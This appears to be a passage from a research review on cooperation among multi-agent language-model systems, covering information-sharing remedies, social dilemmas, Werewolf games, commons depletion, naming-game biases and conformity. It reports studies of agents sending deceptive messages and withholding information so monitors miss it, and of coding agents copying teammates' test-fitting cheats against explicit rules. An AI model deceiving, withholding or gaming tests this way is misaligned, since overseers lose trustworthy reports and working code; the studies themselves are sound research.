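Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies, each added to the original group goal. The first gives agents an explicit procedure: request all the information they need, send information to agents who request it, and submit tasks as soon as they can. The second pays the sender $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece it truthfully shares. Each task needs four pieces, so its bonuses can total 40% of its value. The third hides the revenue board, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts.

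The researchers report the effects as percentage changes from each model's baseline, which makes small gains by weak teams look large. For instance, GPT-4.1-mini's 114% improvement under the third remedy amounts to 13 more tasks. The table instead gives the results as shares of the ceiling.

| Model | Goal only | With procedure | With bonus | With less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-2.5-Pro** | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
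| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| **Gemini-2.5-Flash** | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| **o3** | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro needed little beyond the bare goal, and no remedy raised its score by more than two points. The procedure worked better than the bonus for seven of the eight models. It raised DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini from below half the ceiling to around 80%, which suggests that these models could follow a cooperative plan but did not reliably work one out from the goal.

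Yadav and colleagues instead argue that procedures help models limited by competence and bonuses help those limited by cooperation, and they count GPT-5-mini's gain from the procedure as support. Yet in their own decomposition, GPT-5-mini had 95% competence but failed to cooperate. The two models that did worst with automated replies, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, gained only four and six points from the procedure. Telling a model to request everything it needs doesn't help much if it makes the requests badly. The procedure also tells agents to answer requests, so it addresses failures of both competence and cooperation.

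The bonus made the biggest difference to o3, raising it from 17% to 49%, which fits the evidence that o3 was holding information back. Payoffs alone don't explain its behaviour, though, because an agent maximising its own revenue should have answered every request once the bonus was in place, and o3's response rate rose only from 60% to 69%. The study didn't test the bonus and the procedure together, so we don't know whether o3 would have done better with both.

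Hiding information helped o3-mini more than any other remedy. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks when information was hidden, but its results varied enough between runs that this may be chance. The change removed three things at once, so it can't show whether the revenue board made agents competitive.

Both other remedies depend on the builder already knowing what good cooperation looks like. Agents that follow the procedure exactly will complete about 204 tasks, because the procedure has them wait for requests. The goal alone implies a better plan, sending everything to everyone at the start, which makes 380 tasks possible, but no team came close to that number. The bonus happens to reward this plan because it also covers unrequested pieces. In a job where irrelevant information distracts the recipient, the same bonus would reward agents for hindering each other.

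### Evidence from newer models

The closest studies from 2026 use different tasks, but they suggest that the difficulty remains. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts never mentioned deception or strategy. Even when all the agents had fully aligned goals, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% among competing agents. Most of the aligned agents' deception was impulsive. When agents in the study planned to deceive, they mostly withheld information instead of stating something false, so a monitor that only reads messages would miss the omission.

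Other work suggests that limited competence is a cause of failure. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a shared payoff for the team's final decision and no individual revenue. Its tasks come from legal, financial, medical and software sources, and each requires every fact in a small set. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the team members had to find the facts in longer documents.

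In the main comparison, a coordinator chose which agent to question in each round and then made the final decision, so a fact could go missing because nobody asked for it. On the financial tasks, broader questions led the agents to share more of the evidence. Rewarding the quality of the final decision in training also improved how the agents communicated, although the reward didn't score communication.

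*Silo-Bench* (2026) reports 1,620 experiments in which information was divided among agents. The agents exchanged information actively but often failed to combine what they had gathered. Leaders that emerged without instruction hurt performance on complex tasks because they became bottlenecks. A bonus for sharing would not help such a team, since its agents already share.

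## Telling agents to serve the group when self-interest pulls the other way

In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, agents could help each other without giving anything up. Cooperating often means giving something up, as in the congestion game, where an agent gets less done if it holds back. Game theorists call this a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each player can gain by putting itself first, but everyone ends up worse off if all of them do.

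### Three social dilemmas

In a *public goods game*, players choose how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then split equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Suppose four agents have one token each and the game doubles the pot. If all four contribute, the pot grows to 8 and each agent gets 2. If one agent keeps its token, the other three tokens grow to 6 and each agent gets 1.5, so the free-rider ends up with 2.5. A contributed token returns only half a token to its owner, so an agent always earns more by keeping it. But if all four keep their tokens, each has 1 instead of 2. By the formula for the social-weight threshold, an agent must put a weight of more than 0.67 on the group before it contributes, or 0.98 in a group of 64.

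In a *common-pool game*, players draw on a resource that regrows, such as a fish stock. A player who takes more gains more now but leaves less to regrow. In a *collective-risk game*, players contribute towards a target that protects them all from a possible loss. Each would prefer the others to contribute, but a player whose contribution decides whether the group reaches the target may have a selfish reason to make it.

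### Taking the team goal away from one agent

*Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a team goal matters by taking it away from a single player in the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight agents are Werewolves, who secretly eliminate a player each night. The others form the village: four ordinary Villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who protects one player each night. During the day, everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. The village wins if it gets rid of both Werewolves before they make up half of the surviving players.

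The researchers changed the objective in one player's prompt. A *benevolent* player's objective is for its own team to win, an *individualistic* player's is only to stay alive, and a *malevolent* player's is for its own team to lose. They tested Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini. Each combination of model, role and objective had 30 games, but some of the benevolent games were reused across roles.

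When every player was benevolent, the village won about 71% of games. One individualistic player on the village's side lowered that by 14 percentage points on average, and a malevolent one by as much as 57. The effect of malevolent players was statistically significant in all 12 combinations of model and village role. The effect of individualistic players was significant only for the Qwen Doctor, but thirty games are too few to detect a moderate drop reliably.

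How much damage a player did depended on its role. In all four models, the Doctor was the most harmful individualistic player. It protected itself 24% to 70% of the time, compared with 6% to 15% when benevolent. With Llama, an individualistic Doctor cut the village's win rate from 67% to 40%. An individualistic Villager, which has no special power to withhold, made almost no difference with Qwen (73%, compared with 70%). Among malevolent players, the Seer did the most damage, because it could build trust with true reports and then accuse innocent players. In the regression model, the harm from an objective gap also depended on how strongly each agent pulled toward its own objective.

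A selfish goal also does less harm when it requires the team's success. A Werewolf can survive to the end only if the Werewolves win, and with Gemma and Qwen, the Werewolves won significantly more often when survival was one Werewolf's only goal.

The Seer revealed its role or findings in 53% of its statements when it was benevolent, 37% when it was individualistic and 45% when it was malevolent. For the Doctor, the figures were 44%, 34% and 42%. These counts come from searching for typical phrases and include false claims, so the malevolent agents appear more open than the individualistic ones. The other players usually missed the difference too. When the researchers asked them twice a day whether anyone was pursuing a goal that didn't fit its role, over 90% of their answers in every condition were no.

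### Private goals and a shared reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave agents only private goals. Four copies of a model each managed an electricity user with its own battery and a share in a common reserve. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going throughout the run. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or cooperate. The agents couldn't communicate.

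The reserve could hold 60 kWh and regrew fastest when half full. The agents together needed 11 kWh a round from it unless they switched off some of their flexible demand. When the reserve could regrow by at least 11 kWh a round, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it at or very near a healthy level. When it could regrow by only 9.17 kWh, they almost emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to take electricity from the grid, at least 93% of it in the second half of the 24 rounds, so they had mostly harmed their own later supply.

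The researchers did not test any instruction as a remedy. They raised the models' reasoning effort, but this helped only Gemini. Its reserve had averaged 46% below the level at which it regrows fastest, and higher effort cut that shortfall to 10%.

Selfishness alone does not explain the depletion. The researchers calculate that selfish agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 95% as much as the one before. At 90%, selfish agents would drain it, much as the models did, but a planner maximising the group's total would still preserve it. In theory, either more patience or a group goal would preserve the reserve. But both calculations assume the agents know how the reserve regrows, and the models may not have worked that out.

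An older experiment, GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024), tried to address this problem with a prompt. Five agents share a lake whose remaining fish double each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. The *universalisation* prompt told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that large models such as GPT-4-turbo could sustain the lake with or without this prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. Since the prompt stated the sustainable catch, it may have helped more by sparing the agents a calculation than by making them care about the group. Consistent with this, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures in GovSim to an inability to reason about long-term consequences.

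### What collective and selfish prompts produce

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of goal in all three games. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy and then turn it into code. Half of the prompts called for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half called for a selfish one. The resulting 9,216 programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256.

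The prompts clearly changed behaviour. In the public goods game, strategies written with a collective prompt cooperated in 39% to 68% of the situations tested, compared with 8% to 14% for those written with a selfish prompt. But an instruction to serve the group doesn't determine how much free-riding an agent should tolerate, and the collective prompt led to different strategies across models. In groups of four, the typical Claude or GPT strategy roughly followed the rule of cooperating if at least one other player had cooperated in the previous round, whereas the typical Gemini strategy was closer to requiring that all three had.

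Groups in which every agent had a collective prompt could still do badly. Willis and colleagues report *welfare efficiency*, which is 0% for the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% for the highest. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 collective Gemini strategies reached only about 50%. In their collective-risk game, half of the players have to contribute and further contributions are wasted, so a large group in which everyone contributes reaches only about 75%. Groups did best when about half of the strategies were collective. Agents that all want to help still need a way to decide who does what, as the two cars with a shared payoff did.

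An agent may also contribute out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, all six lost their remaining units with probability p. An agent that pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, keeps the other 20 if the target is reached. If nobody pays, each agent keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only when p is above one half.

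Four of the five models paid about 20 at every positive level of risk. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying helped nobody. The researchers then added a sentence telling each agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average amount each agent paid, and every column uses the same neutral wording.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
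|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The selfish goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's pointless payments. But at a risk of 10%, both still paid a full share, even though the whole group would have been better off on average if nobody had paid. Extreme caution might explain those payments, but it can't explain paying when there is no risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk. When asked separately during games with the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT usually identified the plan with the higher average payoff, yet they paid almost the same amount at low and high risk. The study did not test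 a group goal, so it can't show whether one would have made the agents respond better to what was at stake.

The models also responded imperfectly to their partners. With five scripted partners that never paid, the group could not reach the target, but Qwen and Grok each still paid more than 11 units after the history had made failure certain. The prompt didn't show the running total, so they may have lost count.

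Qwen also tended to stop paying in the last round. Groups of six Gemini agents, nearly all of which paid exactly 2 every round, always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it. When agents pay only their exact share, there is no surplus to cover a partner that pays less.

### When users copy whatever earns most

Prosocial prompts may disappear if users switch to whatever earns them more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and either a collective or a selfish prompt. After every few games, a user compared results with another user chosen at random, and was more likely to copy that user's model and prompt if the other user had earned more. The table shows the population after about 2,000 of these comparisons.

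| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups of 4: users with collective prompts** | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| **Groups of 4: welfare efficiency** | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **Groups of 64: users with collective prompts** | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| **Groups of 64: welfare efficiency** | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish prompts took over in every game. The 23% in the collective-risk game is about what such a group would get if nobody contributed. Small groups did better, partly because some of them, by chance, contain only agents with collective prompts, and these groups can earn more than the rest.

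But even the 56% in the common-pool game is weak evidence that copying favours collective prompts, since random copying would leave about 50%. Gemini had spread to 84% of users in that game, and those users were split almost evenly between collective and selfish prompts. Copying had mostly selected a model whose strategies did well in small groups with either prompt.

With group size fixed at six, Huynh and colleagues found that a larger population of agents available for copying could help. When the population was a single group, agents could only copy members of their own group, where whoever pays less always earns more, and this favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

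With 30 agents in changing groups, the copying process favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk. An agent that makes its group miss the target may earn more than the group's other members but less than agents in groups that succeeded. At low risk, copying favoured Qwen in both populations.

Whether copying compares individuals or groups seems to matter in another experiment too. Huynh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts collapsed into defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. Cooperation is also easier to sustain between two players who meet repeatedly, because each can respond directly to the other's defection. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* reports that cooperation persisted for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.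 Results vary by model, however. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o.

A company that writes all of its agents' prompts can prevent this kind of drift. But the company could still cause the drift by accident if it kept the agents with the best individual results and copied their prompts.

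### Changing the rules of the game

A builder can also leave the agents selfish and make cooperation in their interest. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. Under the original rules, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The researchers then tested four changes to the rules.

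Under *repetition*, the same players continue to another round with 80% probability, so they can punish a free-rider later. Under *reputation*, partners change every round but can see one another's records. *Mediation* lets agents hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. In the four-token game, a mediator could contribute for everyone if all four agents delegate, and otherwise keep the tokens of those who did. An agent that refuses and keeps its token then gets 1 instead of 2. With *contracts*, agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. If an agent that kept its token had to pay the others a total of 0.6, it would get 1.9 instead of 2.5, which is less than the 2 it gets by contributing.

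In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column shows the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Rules | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
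| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | – |
| **Reputation, with earlier partners' records** | 23% | – |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Selection increased cooperation under the three rules for which both figures are available. All four rules can support full cooperation in theory, so the weak result for reputation comes from how the models played. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet.

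These results make a good case for changing the rules when agents belong to different users. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a prosocial prompt works only if users or developers choose to include it, and the copying simulations suggest that many would have a reason to drop it. That objection matters less when one builder writes all of a team's prompts. *CoopEval* also had no condition with a group goal, so it doesn't show whether contracts would work better than a good prompt in such a team.

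Agents also have to adopt a new rule before it can help them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery write and vote on their own laws. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then rejected these laws in the vote.

### Agreement between agents with opposed goals

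Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026) argue in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* that agents with conflicting goals drift into agreement that satisfies neither of them, and that an outside controller can prevent this. In their simulation of a financial website, a site agent tries to get a visitor agent to contact an adviser, while the visitor agent has instructions to resist as a real person might. Across 60,425 simulated sessions, they report a success rate of 78.1% with the controller and 46.1% for a site agent with only a prompt.

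The experiment doesn't establish that the agents drift into agreement. The researchers base that claim on earlier work and on failures they noticed during development, and they don't report how often the drift happened. In the uncontrolled conversation they print, the visitor becomes more resistant and the session ends without a deal.

A session succeeds if the visitor chooses to contact an adviser and reports low resistance at the end, but the controller also limits which resistance scores the visitor can report. Once resistance is falling, for instance, the next score can't be higher than the last. Some of the 32-point gain may therefore come from these limits.

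Shekkizhar and colleagues' hotel negotiations are better evidence of false agreement, because the customer's agent visibly took the hotel's side. That agreement still served the hotel. Liss and colleagues' main measure also favours one party, the site, because it counts a visit as a failure if the visitor finds the information it wanted and leaves without contacting an adviser. For visitors playing a bereaved person, the controller did worse even by this measure, lowering the contact rate from 90% to 66%.

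## Biased conventions among agents that only need to agree

In a social dilemma, an agent can gain at the others' expense. Researchers can remove that motive by giving agents a task in which they score only by matching a partner. If a group still systematically favours one result, conflicting goals can't be the reason.

### The naming game

In the *naming game*, a group needs a name for something, and any name will do. At each step, the experimenter pairs two agents at random, and each picks a name from a short list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent then learns what its partner picked and can use its last few encounters to make its next choice.

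In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran this game with four language models, usually in groups of 24 agents that remembered five encounters. Each partner gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt gave each agent the goal of maximising its own points and did not mention a wider group. Since both partners always receive the same payoff, every encounter is a common-payoff game, and matching on any name on the list is an equally good equilibrium.

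Whole groups came to agree even though the prompt only rewarded agreement within pairs. With ten letters to choose from, groups using three of the four models settled on a single letter within 15 rounds. Each round had as many encounters as there were agents. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

### A bias that no agent starts with

If the names are equally good and the agents have no favourites, each name should win about equally often. To check for favourites, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked agents with no memory to choose between Q and M thousands of times, and found no significant preference in any model. They then ran 40 groups per model.

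They also tested how firmly a group held its convention. They started groups in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents, which always used the other letter. The last two columns of the table give the smallest number of committed agents that converted everyone else to their letter.

| Model | First choices for M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
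|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3.1 groups that began in full agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents. The evidence of bias in Claude is much weaker, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Claude's two conventions were also equally easy to overturn.

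Llama 3.1's first three choices show where the bias comes from. After a match, an agent nearly always repeats its letter, and after a mismatch, it nearly always switches to its partner's letter. This pattern is the same for Q and M, and when a mismatched pair switches, the two agents trade letters, so the overall split doesn't change.

The bias toward M appears at the third choice, among agents with mixed experience. An agent that failed with Q and then with M picks M 55% of the time, while one that failed with them in the reverse order picks M 85% of the time. These figures would add up to 100% if the model treated the letters alike, but they add up to 140%. Across all likely histories, M gets 56% of third choices. Agents then encounter M more often and match on it more often, which gives them more reason to choose it.

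### How a small lean becomes a convention

A toy case shows how this feedback works. Suppose a large group splits evenly between Q and M on its first choices. In each round, every agent hears the names used by three random others and adopts the one it heard more often. The only asymmetry is that an agent that heard Q twice and M once still picks M one time in ten. If x is the share using M, the share in the next round is

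x³ + 3x²(1 − x) + 0.3x(1 − x)²

The terms cover agents that heard M three times, twice and once. M's share rises from 50% to 54% after one round, then to 59%, 66%, 76%, 87% and 96% over the next five rounds, and passes 99% in the seventh.

Agreement on Q is also an equilibrium, since nobody hears M if nobody uses it. A group ends up on Q if M's starting share is below 7/17, or about 41%, and on M if it is above that. The slight lean therefore leads a group that starts evenly split to agree on M.

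A small group can still start below the line by chance. If each agent's first choice is a coin toss, a group of ten has a 38% chance of starting with four or fewer agents on M. The chance of starting below the line is about 4% for a group of 100 and about one in 100 million for a group of 1,000.

### Larger groups are more predictable

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in simulations based on four models, with 11 pairs of socially loaded words such as "man" and "woman". An agent that remembers up to five encounters can be in 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each word, then simulated groups of agents that chose with those probabilities. Runs with the actual models gave very similar results.

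The table compares the toy case with groups of GPT-4o agents that had to agree on "White" or "African". The toy case accounts only for randomness in the first choices. Its one-in-ten lean is arbitrary, so only the shape of the increase is worth comparing.

| Group size | Toy case: groups settling on M | GPT-4o: groups settling on "African" |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 50% | 59.9% |
| **10** | 62% | 72.0% |
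| **100** | 96% | 98.1% |
| **1,000** | 100% | 100% |

Above some size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Groups sometimes favoured a different word from the one that single agents preferred. A single Llama agent leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Individual agents from all four models had almost the same preferences between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

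Flint and colleagues explain small groups by early chance. A word that gets ahead in the first few encounters soon fills most agents' memories, and the group agrees before any lean has had time to matter. In large groups, chance averages out, and an equation describes what happens. Let x_k be the share of agents in memory state k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. Then

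dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the sum counts those arriving. Full agreement on either word is a point where the shares stop changing, and the researchers calculated whether a group would return to it after a small disturbance. Only one agreement was stable in some cases, but in many others both were, and the starting point determined which one the group reached, as in the toy case. A table in Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), an earlier version of the paper, implies that both agreements were stable for all 11 word pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4, but for only two with Llama. With Llama, neither agreement was stable for "less" and "more", and large groups never agreed.

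*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) stresses that the losing convention is often viable. Groups above the threshold size that start from the same conditions just never reach it.

Independent work supports the distinction between luck and bias. Tanaka (*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, 2026) had GPT-4o agents choose between "Dog" and "Cat" with no reward for matching. The winning word varied between groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". In Tanaka's theory, the luck arises because agents share only single words. An undecided agent still has to pick one, and the listener treats this arbitrary choice as evidence. If agents could share their full uncertainty, a perfectly balanced group would stay balanced.

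Flint and colleagues predicted the groups' behaviour from one model's answers when it was given each possible history, so group bias may be detectable in a single agent. Testing an agent only before it has any history misses the bias, but testing it on a range of invented histories could find it.

### Would a shared goal help?

Once all the agents use the same word, every encounter earns the maximum. The agents have met their own goals and reached the best joint outcome, so a common-goal prompt would have nothing to fix. Whether people object to the convention is a separate question, and Flint and colleagues say that their measure of bias does not correspond directly to misalignment with human values. People have little reason to care whether a group settles on Q or M, but a hospital might care if a thousand agents writing case notes all came to use "his" for patients whose sex was unknown.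 The builder could prevent this by putting the right word in every prompt, but would first have to notice that the agents had a choice to make.

There are also doubts about what the naming game measures. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the game on open-weight models and at first found that agents agreed with little negotiation because they preferred the same name on the list. When each agent saw the list in its own random order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the list at every encounter, so list order can't explain their results.

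Bin Tareaf also describes a dispute over whether models are merely reproducing experiments they have read about. Remembering the experiments might explain why groups agree, but it explains the bias poorly. The bias also appeared when the names were random six-character strings, and a model that remembered the experiment would still not know which string to favour. A better reason for caution is that both studies by Flint and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier.

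### Groups that follow the majority

Agents may also follow one another when they get no reward for agreeing. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 agents one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' opinions and had to state which opinion it supported. The agent had no memory, did not see its own earlier opinion, and received no goal or reward.

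The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Let m be the share of agents holding opinion A minus the share holding B, so that m is 0 for an even split and −1 if everyone holds B. In almost all cases, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its lean towards A. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent facing an even split chooses A 69% of the time, so an evenly divided group moves towards A. But if 90% of the others hold B, the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. Because this is less than the 10% who already hold A, support for A shrinks until the group settles at about 94% for B. With h at 0.3, the agent would choose A 12% of the time, and the group would gradually return to A.

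In general, a group can stay on the side it leans against only if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. To test the formula, the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the side they leaned against. The limit correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that returned.

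The outcome depends on both the model and the topic. Gemma 3 27B groups that started evenly divided always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% started with "biological sex classification", virtually all of them kept it. Llama 3.1 8B groups returned to "gender self-identification" from any start, and Gemma groups always came back to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels". By the formula, a group could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. Rewording the prompt could move a pair across the limit.

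Temporary agents can have a lasting effect on a group's opinion. The researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a Gemma group of 50, and the group kept the new view on gender after those agents left. On energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues expect more capable models to be more vulnerable because they follow majorities more closely. Their comparison of larger and smaller models is consistent with this in three model families, but the effect was strong in only one.

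The researchers call a group misaligned when it settles on a view that it would not have reached from an even start. This standard is much weaker than agreement with what people intend, because it treats the models' default as correct. The opinion pairs include cats and dogs, pizza and pasta, and mandatory and voluntary voting, and no user has asked for either answer. If a model's default were wrong, a group that moved away from it would count as misaligned even as it came closer to what its users wanted. The agents also had only a list of opinions to base their choices on. An agent with evidence or a task might give the majority less weight.

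### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether coding agents would imitate their teammates against an explicit instruction. The agents received problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Every agent had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task properly. Agents in a team could also open a record of their teammates' latest code, usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

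When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This is a large *single-versus-team gap*, the difference in safety score between one agent and a team built on the same model.

One explanation is that the label worked as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. Another explanation is that the record showed agents a method that worked. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still copied it.

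Calling this "contagion" may overstate the teammate's role. When Vaid presented the same accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's.

The experiments never varied the agents' goals, so they can't show whether a common-goal prompt would reduce the copying. Giving every agent the same instructions was not enough, because the agents' stated objectives were identical and included the rule against cheating, yet their effective objectives moved away from that rule together. Unlike in the naming game, no agent earned anything by matching a teammate. Asking the team to get its code accepted might well make things worse, given the effect of a single sentence about acceptance.

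Models also differ greatly here. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The first 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat.

The cheating also did not last as a convention the way a name did. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, one planted cheater raised cheating from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Cheating carried over more when the same agent continued in one conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on a new one, compared with 32% after an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's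 notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%.

Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. When a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it as accepted. Vaid therefore suggests that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

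## Fitting prompts and weights to a team score

Yadav and colleagues' agents usually did better with a written procedure than with only the goal, but someone had to know a good procedure first. Fitting the agents to a team score, either by having a program search for better prompts or by training the models' weights, removes that requirement.

### Prompts that help the next agent

*MASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure in which an agent follows its instructions well but its output misleads the agent that reads it. The main test team is a chain of four agents, all running the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. A predictor answers a question, a reflector criticises the answer, a second predictor tries again, and a second reflector gives the final answer.

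The program improves one agent's prompt at a time. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads examples of the agent's work and proposes new prompts. The team then answers ten questions with the old prompt and with each new one, and Gemini compares the results. A new prompt's score is the average over these questions of

R = 0.4L + 0.4N + 0.2G

where L is 1 if Gemini prefers the agent's new output, N is the share of the agents directly after it whose new output Gemini prefers, and G is 1 if Gemini prefers the team's new final answer. A prompt that makes an agent's own output look better and everything after it worse earns 0.4. A prompt that does the reverse earns 0.6.

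The program keeps each agent's two best prompts before moving on to the next agent, and it goes through the whole team three times. Each change alters what later agents read, so the program scores the kept prompts again whenever it returns to an agent. It needs about 50 questions but not their correct answers.

Wang and colleagues count a question as a *misalignment case* if L is 1 but either G is 0 or some agent directly afterwards did not improve. When the program asks Gemini for new prompts, it includes up to three such cases. The researchers report that these cases became less common as the search went on, though they show this only in a graph.

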